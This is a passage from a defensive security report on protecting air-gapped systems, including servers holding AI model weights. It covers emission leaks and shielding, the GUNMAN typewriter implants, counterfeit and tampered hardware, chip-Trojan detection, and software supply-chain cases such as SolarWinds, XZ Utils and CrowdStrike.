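| SPECTER, by watching a mouse | 1 | 4 minutes | 44 hours | 250,000 years |
| SmartAttack | 50 | 5 seconds | 53 minutes | 5,000 years |
| Worked example | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 250 years |
| TrojPix, peak rate at 20 metres | 8.1 million | Almost instant | 0.02 seconds | 11 days |

Large file size is therefore a good defence against slow channels but not against TrojPix. The eleven-day estimate is optimistic for the attacker, because a terabyte would take about 46 days at the speed of the actual file transfer. TrojPix also needs a connected screen, and it stops sending whenever someone moves the mouse. Many servers have no screen, although malware might be able to copy the weights to a workstation that has one.

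A slow leak rate does little to protect encryption keys. Even SPECTER could leak one within minutes. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the data, perhaps from a discarded backup disk, may need only the key.

### Shielding, distance and wiring

A continuous metal enclosure blocks radio waves in both directions. When Staat and colleagues put their board in a shielding box, or in a plastic case wrapped in aluminium foil, they could no longer detect any reception.

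Partial shielding is less reliable. Zhang and colleagues wrapped an already shielded video cable in four different materials, and at least 91% of TrojPix's raw bits still arrived correctly at 20 metres. Correcting a 9% error rate uses up at least 44% of the channel, but the remainder is still fast enough to steal documents. A fibre-optic video cable would be better because it carries light instead of electric current. SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) also recommends fibre, but gives priority to keeping the malware out.

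Controlled distance means keeping unauthorised people and their receivers out of a zone around the equipment. This is easy for a base with plenty of land but often impossible for an embassy in a city centre.

Separate wiring guards against signals that escape along metal. Engineers call wiring that carries readable secrets red, and wiring that carries encrypted or ordinary data black. If the two run side by side, the red cable can induce a faint copy of its signal in the black one, which may lead out of the building. Keeping them apart is called red-black separation, a term Guri (2024) also applies to whole networks in *Mind The Gap*. Power lines and any other wires that leave a shielded room need filters because they can also carry signals out.

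Masking seems less effective than it once was. The ten-teleprinter rule relied on similar signals obscuring one another, but three extra monitors within half a metre of the target reduced TrojPix's accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.8%. Sound is easier to deal with, because staff can remove speakers from secret computers and leave their watches outside the room.

### What a passed emission test shows

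In an emission test, technicians run known data through the equipment, search for signals that vary with that data, and compare their strength with a limit. NATO's equipment standard, SDIP-27, has three levels, which assume that an eavesdropper can get within about 1, 20 or 100 metres. The limits are classified, so an outsider can learn that a computer passed, but not by how much or how strict the limit was.

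Passing an emissions test is good evidence that a particular configuration stayed below the limit at the frequencies the technicians searched. It may be weak evidence about the same computer with a new monitor, a longer cable or a worn door seal on its shielded room. Repairs can also matter. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) is about repaired keyboards whose radio emissions reveal what people type. If the original assessment assumed that nobody could get as close as the building across the street, a new tenant there can invalidate the result even if the equipment hasn't changed.

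Better receivers also make old results less reassuring. The limit may have been set on the assumption that a human analyst would study a noisy trace, but an eavesdropper can now use a neural network. Malware can also make a much fainter signal readable by repeating a pattern that the receiver already knows. It is unclear how well certified equipment would resist TrojPix, since Zhang and colleagues tested only ordinary commercial monitors and cables.

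Conventional emission tests also measure only what a device emits in normal use. Staat and colleagues point out that a pass therefore doesn't guarantee protection against signals going in. In the radio-injection experiments, Yan and colleagues found no trace of the secret signals when they listened passively to four common types of component at frequencies from 0 to 2 gigahertz, but the same components leaked once the team aimed a radio signal at them. An assessor worried about a well-equipped adversary needs to test for both effects or rely on a shielded room that blocks both.

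### Why there are so few public cases

None of the 17 malware frameworks in ESET's study used physical emissions to get data out. The best public evidence of interception in the field is much older and comes from the NSA history. In 1962, an American officer in Japan was inspecting the 200-foot zone around a small code centre when he noticed an antenna hidden under the eaves of a hospital carport, perhaps 100 feet away. It was gone the next day. In 1964, Americans found more than 40 microphones in their Moscow embassy and a large metal grid buried in the ceiling above the communications area.

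Both discoveries suggest that a foreign service thought it was worth trying to recover messages, though neither proves that anyone succeeded. The Soviet Union seems to have understood the danger early. Its 1954 rules on radio interference were stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, even though teleprinters produced less interference.

The NSA released this history only in 2007, about 45 years after the discovery in Japan. With a similar delay, the public would not learn of a 2010 operation until the mid-2050s. The released copy still has large gaps, including in the passages on "Seismics" and "Flooding". In March 2026, Senator Ron Wyden's office announced in *Wyden, Brown Call on Federal Watchdog to Investigate Risks* that two members of Congress had requested an investigation into whether the government and electronics manufacturers have adequate defences. The announcement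 cites the Congressional Research Service as noting that much about the subject remains classified.

The shortage of cases is more informative about covert channels than about passive interception. A covert channel needs malware, and researchers who find the malware can see what it was built to do. They have examined many samples designed for air-gapped networks without confirming that any used emissions, which suggests that attackers rarely use this method, probably because USB drives are easier. Passive interception leaves no malware to find, so public records would look much the same whether intelligence services use it often or no longer use it at all.

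Location is therefore a better guide to the risk than the number of known cases. A receiver has to be fairly close to its target, often for days, and somebody has to put it there. That is quite plausible at an embassy that shares a wall with its neighbours, so shielding is probably worth the expense there. The operators of a data centre in the middle of a large guarded base would probably do more good by spending the same money on controlling removable drives.

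## Can tampered hardware be found before it is installed?

In 1984, in a project code-named GUNMAN, the NSA shipped about 11 tons of equipment home from the US embassy in Moscow to search it for Soviet listening devices. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), the agency's history of the project, explains that a friendly government had found an implant in its own embassy's equipment the year before. NSA analysts judged that most technicians would miss such a device even if they took the machine apart, so the agency replaced almost everything in the Moscow embassy that plugged into a wall socket and examined the old machines at its headquarters in Maryland.

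About 25 people inspected each item, X-rayed it and compared the film with a known standard for that model. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on the power switch of an IBM Selectric typewriter and decided to X-ray the whole machine. A metal bar that looked solid was full of circuits, which sensed the movements of the parts that positioned the typing ball and sent the typed characters by radio to a nearby listening post. The technician attributed the discovery to luck, because anyone who had looked at so many X-rays could easily have missed it.

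Investigators found 16 bugged typewriters, 13 in Moscow and three in the Leningrad consulate. The first had reached Moscow in late 1976, so the bugging had gone unnoticed for about eight years. Soviet intelligence officers probably fitted the implants while the typewriters were in customs, which NSA engineers thought would take a skilled technician half an hour. The typewriters are a much clearer case of secrets being sent out by radio than anything in ESET's study of malware.

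American inspectors had examined typewriters at the embassy in 1978. The technician assumed an implant would draw on the typewriter's power supply and so X-rayed only the motor and the parts that start it, but the implants of that period ran on batteries. Radio sweeps also failed, because the transmissions were too short for the inspectors' ageing equipment to register and used the same frequency band as Soviet television. The Soviets could also switch the implants off by remote control when an inspection team was nearby.

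GUNMAN succeeded because the NSA had clean machines for comparison and did not limit the search to places where it expected to find something. Poor records still hampered the investigation. The embassy had no central inventory, and the equipment often did not match its diagrams. The FBI could not establish who had used the bugged typewriters, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

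### Fakes, implants, firmware and altered chips

Several things can be wrong with hardware when it arrives, and an inspection that detects one may be unable to detect another. The table includes firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a component.

| Problem | What has changed | How an inspector might find it |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit part | Someone has relabelled an old, cheap or rejected part as a better one | Check the markings, test performance, open some samples |
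| Implant added in transit | A genuine product contains an extra component | X-ray it and compare it with a clean unit |
| Malicious firmware | The hardware is genuine but its built-in software is not | Read out the stored software and compare it with the manufacturer's file |
| Altered chip design | Some circuits inside the chip differ from the designer's plan | Compare microscope images with the design file |

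A test that shows a machine working normally is some evidence that it isn't counterfeit, but almost no evidence that it is free of implants. Counterfeiters want to make money, and their products often fail, while a spy wants the product to work perfectly, as the bugged typewriters did.

### Fake parts in military equipment

After a year-long investigation, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the American defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. It followed well over 100 of these back to their source and traced more than 70% of the suspect parts to China. More than 650 companies had supplied the parts, each with its own network of suppliers. One batch, for filters on Navy helicopters, changed hands five times before it reached the company that built the filters. In each of the three cases the committee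 studied closely, the Defense Department did not know it had counterfeits installed.

Some companies used harsh solvents to check whether the markings on parts were authentic, or opened samples to look at the chip inside, while others accepted parts after a basic functional test. In one case, a Chinese supplier chose 18 memory chips for a distributor to test on behalf of L-3 Communications, a defence contractor. The 18 passed, and the supplier then sold the company more than 10,000. Because the supplier picked the sample, it could have left out any fakes. A random sample of 18 would almost certainly have included some if even half of the chips sold were fake.

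Congress tightened the rules on counterfeits at the end of 2011, but sales of fakes continued. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Massive Scheme to Traffic in Fraudulent and Counterfeit Cisco Networking* (2024) announced a prison sentence of six and a half years for Onur Aksoy, who had sold tens of thousands of fake Cisco network devices, partly through Amazon and eBay. Counterfeiters in China had altered older models, some of them discarded, to look like new, more expensive ones. Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, and Cisco sent seven letters telling Aksoy to stop.

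Many devices from Aksoy's companies were found in classified information systems, and others in systems supporting F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters. Officials said greed drove the fraud and did not mention spying in their announcement. However, an intelligence service could have sent altered devices by the same route. The counterfeiters had also added components to defeat Cisco's checks for genuine hardware, so a buyer who relied on those checks would have accepted the counterfeits as genuine.

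### Bloomberg's Supermicro story

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published the best-known recent allegation of hardware tampering, which is also among the most disputed. It reported that Chinese agents had put spy chips the size of a grain on circuit boards made by Supermicro, a Californian server company, and that the boards had reached companies including Apple and Amazon. *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* (Hackett, 2021) recounts that nearly all the companies and authorities involved, including the NSA, denied the story. Security experts disputed its technical details, and one of its named sources disavowed it.

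A statement from Supermicro (2018) quotes Amazon's denial that it had ever found malicious chips in Supermicro's boards. Apple's best guess was that Bloomberg had confused the matter with an infected driver that Apple found on a single Supermicro server in 2016. MacRumors' *Department of Homeland Security Has 'No Reason to Doubt' Apple's Denial* (2018) reports that the department had "no reason to doubt" the companies and said Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the same view.

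That December, Supermicro (2018) wrote to customers that an outside firm had tested a "representative sample" of its boards, including the type in the article, and found nothing malicious. The letter did not give the sample size.

Bloomberg never retracted the story, and published a longer one in 2021. *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (Schneier, 2021) cites 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials as saying that the government had been investigating China's use of Supermicro products for much of a decade. Gizmodo reported that one unnamed source spoke of an implant on thousands of servers. Supermicro (2021) called the new article a "mishmash" of inaccurate allegations, and quoted the NSA as saying it could not confirm that the incident had ever occurred.

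In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, the security expert Schneier (2018) found such an attack plausible but did not believe that this one had happened. He argued that if someone had put malicious chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared, and that there are easier ways to plant a back door. This is a good argument against a mass attack, since thousands of altered servers would give many engineers a chance to find one. It is much weaker against an attack on a few boards meant for one chosen customer, which the outside firm's sample could also easily have missed. The 2018 story is therefore poor evidence that an attack took place, but the denials don't show that a smaller one would have been discovered.

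### Comparing a chip with its design

A change inside a chip, called a hardware Trojan, can be harder to find than an implant on a circuit board because it is not a separate object and may affect only a few circuits among millions. Most companies that design chips send their design files to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, so someone could alter the files there or in transit.

Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether inspectors could detect such changes by comparing microscope images of four chips with their design files. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where smaller numbers mean smaller circuits. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not modify finished chips, so one of them made ten changes to each chip's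 design files instead. The others then searched for mismatches without knowing what or where they were. Puschner and colleagues reported the following results.

| Generation | Cells (small logic blocks) on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
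| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to reasonably check by eye. Dust and debris obscured 161 cells. All three missed changes were on the 28 nm chip, and in each, one working cell had replaced another. That chip had only six such replacements, so the true miss rate for this kind of change could be from about 12% to 88%.

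In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with better software and missed none of the replaced cells. But they also found that the 28 nm chip's library of standard cells included five pairs that did different jobs but that the new method could not tell apart. In the most similar pairs, one cell typically gives the opposite output to the other, so a swap inverts the result. The original team had chosen its replacements at random, whereas a skilled attacker would swap cells that look alike, and better software may not solve this problem.

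Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor to show what an attacker could do with look-alike cells. Swapping two cells in the 28 nm version made the processor treat every program as having full privileges. They tested this in simulation and did not manufacture the chip. More expensive imaging that reveals the chemical treatment of the silicon might distinguish some of the look-alike pairs. More simply, designers could avoid these cells, which Dorschel and colleagues expect would have little effect on chip area or speed.

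Image comparison also needs a design file the inspector can trust. If a Trojan entered the original design through a dishonest employee, compromised design software or a circuit bought from another company, the chip would match the file and the comparison would not reveal it. Both studies assume that the original design contains no Trojan. A buyer must also get the file, which a commercial chipmaker is unlikely to hand over.

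The inspection destroys the chip. Puschner and colleagues had to mill and etch away a layer of silicon from the back before they could see the cells with an electron microscope. X-ray methods that leave the chip intact need a particle accelerator to show comparable detail, and infrared imaging is not sharp enough. The inspector therefore has to infer the condition of the other chips from the one inspected.

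Imaging a large AI chip this way would also be very slow. Puschner and colleagues took 36 hours to image 0.962 square millimetres of the 28 nm chip. At that speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's H100 (36 hours × 800 ÷ 0.962 ≈ 30,000 hours). Several faster microscopes would shorten this considerably, but the H100's circuits are much smaller than those of a 28 nm chip.

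Designers can try to make a chip layout harder to tamper with. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 designers strengthened 7 nm layouts while three experts attacked them. Even highly optimised layouts still had some exploitable weaknesses.

### How many units to inspect

When an inspection is slow or destructive, buyers can examine only a sample. Suppose that someone has tampered with 5 of 1,000 units and an inspector picks 100 at random. The inspector misses the tampering only if all five are among the 900 left alone, and the probability of that is:

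(900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) ÷ (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 0.59

The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 41%. Raising it to 95% would require inspecting about 450 units, so a destructive test would ruin nearly half the order. Inspecting 100 units would reveal the tampering more than 99% of the time if the attacker had altered 50 units, but only 10% of the time if the attacker had altered one.

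These figures hold only if the inspector recognises every tampered unit in the sample. If the test misses half the tampering, as it did for replaced cells on the 28 nm chip, the 41% falls to about 23%.

Buyers can improve their chances of finding tampered hardware by picking units from a supplier's ordinary stock without revealing who the units are for. An attacker would then have to alter many units to be fairly sure of reaching the right customer, and inspecting a sample is a good way to catch tampering on that scale.

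Sampling also can't detect an implant added after the inspection. To guard against this, the NSA protected the replacement equipment it sent to Moscow with plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, staples with microscopic markings, and light sensors that recorded when anyone opened a trailer. Precautions like these depend on the recipients using them properly. Maneki describes an NSA chemist who visited a Navy ship in 1984 and found that the custodian of its encryption keys had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister at once, so it no longer protected them.

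### Firmware in AI servers

An AI server contains many small computers. A common design has eight accelerators, the chips that do most of a model's calculations, along with network cards and storage drives, each with its own firmware. The server also has a baseboard management controller, which lets administrators remotely switch the machine on, reinstall its software and view its screen. The controller has its own processor and usually its own network port, and it keeps running when the rest of the server is off.

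Someone who takes over the management controller can control much of the server without being visible in the main operating system, where security software runs. Accelerator firmware is close to unencrypted model weights and user questions. On an isolated network, hostile firmware could not simply contact its makers over the internet, but it could still corrupt results or shut the server down on a set date. It could also pass data to another network if a technician had plugged the management port into one, so an inspector needs to trace the management cables as carefully as the main ones.

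Schneier's argument allows for back doors in firmware, which are among the easier ones to plant because they need no extra part. Even Bloomberg's 2021 claims about Pentagon servers, as Gizmodo summarised them, were partly about altered code. An X-ray can't detect altered firmware, because a memory chip looks the same whatever it stores.

A technician can instead read the memory chip with separate equipment and compare its contents with the manufacturer's file. This does not damage the server, so a buyer can check every machine rather than a sample. Reading the firmware through the component itself is less reliable, because hostile firmware could return a clean copy. Many newer components can also produce an attestation, a signed report of the software they have loaded, but physical changes can defeat a manufacturer's checks, as the fake Cisco devices showed.

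Some components store firmware where outside equipment cannot read it, and manufacturers don't always publish a file to compare it with. Even if the firmware matches the published file exactly, the match shows only that the firmware is what the manufacturer released. It could not settle a dispute about whether the manufacturer can be trusted. In 2025, for example, China alleged that Nvidia's H20 chips have back doors, which Nvidia denies.

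### Trusted foundries and banned suppliers

The US government guards against chip tampering largely by controlling who makes the chips. Its Trusted Foundry program began in 2004, and the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) now accredits companies to design, make, package and test chips. A Pentagon instruction requires certain critical systems to use an accredited supplier for any chips custom-made for a particular military use. Defense and Munitions' *US government awards Global Foundries new 3 billion dollar 10 year contract* reports that the latest contract for GlobalFoundries, one of these suppliers, is its third in a row. GovConWire's *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle* reports that DMEA has also sought bids from more US foundries.

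Accreditation mainly checks a supplier's people, buildings and procedures. It makes tampering at the foundry less likely but gives a buyer no direct evidence about any particular chip.

The government also plans to exclude some suppliers. In February 2026 the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) proposed rules for a ban that takes effect on 23 December 2027. The ban covers three Chinese companies, SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026). CXMT makes memory chips and YMTC makes storage chips, and servers use a lot of both. The ban should reduce the risk from those companies, but it would not stop someone from adding an implant to a server built entirely from approved parts.

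AI accelerators mostly fall outside the trusted-supplier rule because they are commercial products, not custom military chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the leading ones, and GlobalFoundries could not easily replace it because it stopped developing 7 nm chips in 2018. Under another DoD instruction, officials must develop "evidence-based assurance" for microelectronics, which could eventually mean judging a chip by tests as well as by its origin. No published inspection method comes close to providing that assurance yet for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors, so military buyers largely have to trust that the inside of the chip has not been tampered with.

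## What can a software update carry into an isolated network?

A buyer who trusts every chip in a server still has to keep updating its software with files from dozens of companies and volunteer projects. An update can be a better way for an attacker to get malicious code into the network than a stray USB drive, because staff install updates deliberately, often on every machine and with full administrator rights.

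### From the developer to the isolated machine

Suppose a company fixes a flaw in the map viewer that analysts use on an air-gapped network. The fix might reach them as follows, though details vary by site.

1. Writing. A developer changes the source code, the text that programmers read and edit, and a colleague reviews the change. The site trusts both of them, along with the authors of any outside components in the viewer.
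2. Building. A build server runs a compiler, a program that turns source code into files a processor can run. Automated tests check that the viewer still works. Hardly anyone reads the finished program files, so the site trusts whoever controls the build server.
3. Signing. The company computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. The site trusts the company to guard the key and to sign only its own work.
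4. Download. A technician fetches the update on an internet-connected computer and checks the signature with the company's public key. The technician has to be sure that the public key really is the company's.
5. Scanning. Antivirus programs compare the file with known malware and look for suspicious behaviour. The site trusts their makers to have seen something similar before.
6. Transfer. The technician writes the file to a disc that nobody can alter afterwards, or sends it through a data diode. A second person compares the hash on the far side. The site trusts both people and the computer that wrote the disc.
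7. Testing. Administrators install the update on a few spare machines and watch for crashes or unexpected connection attempts. They are relying on any fault to appear during the trial.
8. Installation. Administrators update the real machines in batches and keep the old version in case they need it. The site trusts the server that distributes the files, which can install programs everywhere on the network.

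An assessor can watch every step in person from the download onwards. But the supplier writes, builds and signs the update on its own premises, perhaps in another country, and most of the site's later checks only confirm that the file is the one the supplier released.

### SolarWinds, 2020

A valid signature is good evidence of where a file came from, but not that the file is harmless. SolarWinds, a Texas company, learned this when hackers tampered with Orion, its software that administrators use to monitor their networks. The hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, were inside the company by September 2019. In October they added harmless code to an Orion release, apparently to see whether anyone would notice.

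In early 2020 the hackers put a program on the build server. Every second, it checked whether the server was building Orion. During a build, it replaced one source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original. Developers who reviewed the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the finished update as usual.

SolarWinds began releasing tampered updates to its Orion software in March 2020 and estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers installed one. The hackers went on to compromise about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, according to a later White House count. Nobody exposed the operation until December, when the security company FireEye traced a theft of its own tools to Orion.

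A site that scanned and tested the update would probably have approved it, because the back door did nothing for up to two weeks after installation and stayed inactive if it detected certain security tools. The hackers had designed it for remote spying, so it would probably have sat idle on an air-gapped network, where it could not have reached its controllers. But the same update could have carried a program with its instructions built in, as Stuxnet's were.

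### XZ Utils, 2024

Most versions of the Linux operating system include XZ Utils, a free set of programs for compressing files. For years one unpaid volunteer maintained it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Other accounts, probably controlled by the same people, complained that the maintainer was too slow and should share the work. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and was soon publishing releases.

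The releases of February and March 2024 contained a back door that would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Most of its code was hidden in files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was in the release archive but not in the public code repository, where other programmers were more likely to look. Jia Tan signed the archives with a genuine key.

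Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door on a test machine after noticing that remote logins took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In the 34 days since the first bad release, the back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems but almost none of the stable versions that organisations normally run.

Unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who had to break into a company, Jia Tan was given the authority to publish. Signature checks cannot guard against an authorised signer, and a site that vets its own staff for years has no comparable way to vet a volunteer known only by an email address. An isolated network would have kept outsiders away from the compromised login service, but someone who already controlled one machine inside could have used that service to reach others.

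### CrowdStrike, July 2024

An update can also do great harm by accident. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows and receives frequent data files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent a file with a rule that used 21 input values, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, Windows crashed.

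CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and the insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Many machines crashed again on every restart, so technicians had to visit them one by one. CrowdStrike's testing had missed the fault because earlier rules accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never read it.

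A trial on a single spare machine would have revealed the problem within minutes. Some customers delayed new versions of CrowdStrike's program for this reason, but their settings did not apply to the data files. An air-gapped site that moves updates by disc would most likely never have received the bad file. But if it had installed the file everywhere at once, it would have needed enough technicians with security clearance on site to repair every machine by hand.

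### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Even if a defence ministry reads all the source code and builds the programs itself, that may not be enough to make an update safe. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it translates and build each new version with an older one, and his argument depends on this.

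An attacker could alter a compiler's source code so that, whenever the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it makes that program also accept a secret password the attacker chose. Anyone who read the compiler's source code could see this change, so the attacker could add a second one that makes the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it translates its own source code. After building this compiler once, the attacker could delete both changes from the source.

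The compiler in use still contains both tricks, even though the source code of the compiler and the password program is now clean. When anyone uses it to build a new compiler from the clean source, the new one contains them too. Reading the source code would therefore never reveal the back door. Thompson had built such a compiler, and credited the idea to an Air Force security review of an earlier operating system.

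Attackers have used simpler versions. In 2015 someone circulated altered copies of Xcode, Apple's software for building apps. These copies added hidden code to thousands of iPhone apps whose developers had written nothing malicious.

The American computer scientist David Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a test for Thompson's attack. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its source code, and T a second compiler of unrelated origin.

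1. Use T to compile s. Call the result B.
2. Use B to compile s again. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A will normally contain different instructions, because different compilers made them. But if A is a faithful build of s, both should produce identical output from the same input. C is what B produces from s. If A is faithful and was built with an earlier copy of itself, compiling s with A reproduces A, so C and A should match exactly. If A contains Thompson's tricks and T does not, C will lack them and will not match A.

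Wheeler proved the result formally in a 2009 dissertation and applied the method to four compilers. One was GCC, a widely used compiler, which Wheeler checked using an Intel compiler. Another was a small compiler with a deliberate back door, which the test exposed.

The proof depends on several assumptions. T may contain back doors, but not one that affects s in the same way. The compilers must always produce the same output from the same input. The computer that runs the test and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read the source. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. Wheeler's first attempt, on a small C compiler, initially failed because of ordinary bugs.

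Diverse double-compiling is therefore a real but limited answer to Thompson. It replaces trust in one compiler with the weaker assumption that an attacker has not corrupted two unrelated compilers in the same way. That assumption is probably safe if one of them was written decades ago for a different kind of machine.

### Reproducible builds and bills of materials

Most software makers cannot build the same program file twice from the same source code, because compilers and packaging tools insert details such as the build time or a folder name. In a reproducible build, developers remove these differences so that independent parties can turn the same source code into identical files. Volunteers at Debian, a major version of Linux, can now do this for more than 90% of its packages in test conditions.

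Comparing independent builds of the same source protects against an attack on one build server. If an attacker had a 5% chance of controlling each of three independent builders, the chance of controlling all three would be about 1 in 8,000 (0.05³). The builders are much less independent if they all use the same compiler, and the comparison cannot reveal malicious code that was already in the source. Customers of closed-source products usually can't rebuild them, although a defence ministry may have enough bargaining power to demand the source code.

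A software bill of materials lists the components in a product and their versions. When someone finds a flaw in a component, a site can search its lists and know within minutes which programs use it. This is especially useful for an isolated network, because staff can keep a copy of the lists outside and search it without accessing the network. But the supplier usually writes the list, so someone would have to examine the program files to confirm that it is complete. A correctly listed component can also be malicious.

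| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the file came from its maker | No help | No help | No help |
| Rebuild from source and compare | Would have exposed the altered build | No help to anyone who rebuilt from the release archive | No help |
| Consult a bill of materials | Could have located copies of Orion, but not the back door | Could have located the bad versions quickly | Little help |
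| Try the update on spare machines | Probably no help | Helpful only to someone as attentive as Freund | Would have revealed the crash |

### Britain's Huawei evaluation centre

The longest public attempt to check a supplier's software by reading it began in 2010, when the Chinese company Huawei opened and paid for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Security-cleared British staff there could examine the source code of equipment Huawei sold to British phone companies. An oversight board with members from the intelligence agency GCHQ began publishing annual reports in 2015.

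In 2018 alone, the staff reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the phone companies. One version of Huawei's mobile base station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption component, in four different versions. Some were old and had publicly known flaws. Officials blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not think the Chinese state had planted them.

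The centre had even more trouble confirming that it was reading the right code. Staff tried to rebuild Huawei's programs from source and match them to the files on British networks, but Huawei's build process was complicated and poorly controlled, and some of its tools gave different output each time. After eight years of access to the source code, the board still could not be confident that the code its experts had studied was the code in use. In 2018 and 2019 it said it could offer only limited assurance about the equipment.

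The result is discouraging because few customers will ever get this much access to a supplier's source code. But the centre did produce useful evidence of how badly Huawei controlled its builds. A buyer could learn something similar much sooner by asking for a reproducible build before reading the code. In 2020 Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, partly because new American sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers.

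### What American suppliers have to declare

The US government once relied on a much lighter check. Starting in 2022, it told federal agencies to collect forms in which software companies declared that they followed certain secure development practices. Officials called this form an attestation, but unlike a machine's attestation, it was only a company's statement about its own conduct.

In January 2026 the White House budget director cancelled the requirement that agencies collect the form. His memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), called the requirement "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it neglected insecure hardware. Each agency must still keep a full inventory of its software and hardware and set its own rules for checking them. It may keep using the form, and its contracts may include a right to obtain bills of materials. The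 administration had already withdrawn a plan to add the forms to federal purchasing regulations, according to *Software De-Simplified* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* calls it odd that the new policy still endorses resources created under the old one. Two agencies may now hold quite different evidence about the same product, so an assessor can infer little from federal use of a program about what anyone checked. The loss of the form itself seems modest, because SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith in the spring of 2020, while its build server was inserting the back door.

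### The risk of waiting

If updates can carry back doors, a site might prefer to install them late, after other people have found the problems. A one-day delay would have avoided the CrowdStrike failure, but a site would have had to wait five weeks to avoid the XZ back door and almost nine months to avoid the first tampered Orion update.

However, delaying an update leaves known flaws open. A published fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Isolation gives a site more time to update, since an attacker first needs a way in, but many of the malware frameworks in ESET's study exploited flaws that software makers had already fixed.

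Suppose that one update in 2,000 (0.05%) contains something malicious that other users would discover within five weeks, and that each week of delay carries a 0.1% chance that an attacker exploits a flaw the update would have fixed. Waiting five weeks then avoids a 0.05% risk but adds a risk of about 0.5%, so the site should update promptly if the two kinds of breach would be equally harmful. If strict control of removable drives cuts the weekly risk to 0.005%, waiting adds only 0.025% and becomes the better choice. Nobody knows the real figures, but the right delay depends on how well the site controls the other ways into its network. Many sites would benefit from installing urgent security fixes within days and waiting months to install new features.

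Hurried updates can also stop a network from working. In November 2026, NSANet, which NSA employees use to exchange classified information, was disrupted for three days (Matishak, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that installing fixes for PHP, a common programming language, had "caused some of these systems to not come back up". Officials denied that there had been a cyberattack. During the outage, the agency closed its headquarters campus to most employees one evening and staggered their arrival the next day, though a source said classified national security work was continuing (Matishak, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, 2026).

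Officials have not explained how the NSA tested the fixes beforehand. One of its classified networks depended on the same public programming language as many ordinary websites, so the agency had to bring in the same urgent changes.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

All of these precautions assume that only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature. On 2 December 2026, the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not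 name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

It is therefore not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect update signatures. The advice that the NSA issued on the same day as the announcement offers some clues. In it, the NSA tells operators of national security systems to look for several algorithms, including two signature methods, DSA and EdDSA, and most of the smaller elliptic curves (a family of equations behind many modern signatures). As Matishak and Martin point out, some of the listed methods are widely used to sign software, but the NSA does not describe any of them as broken, and none had been approved for national security systems.

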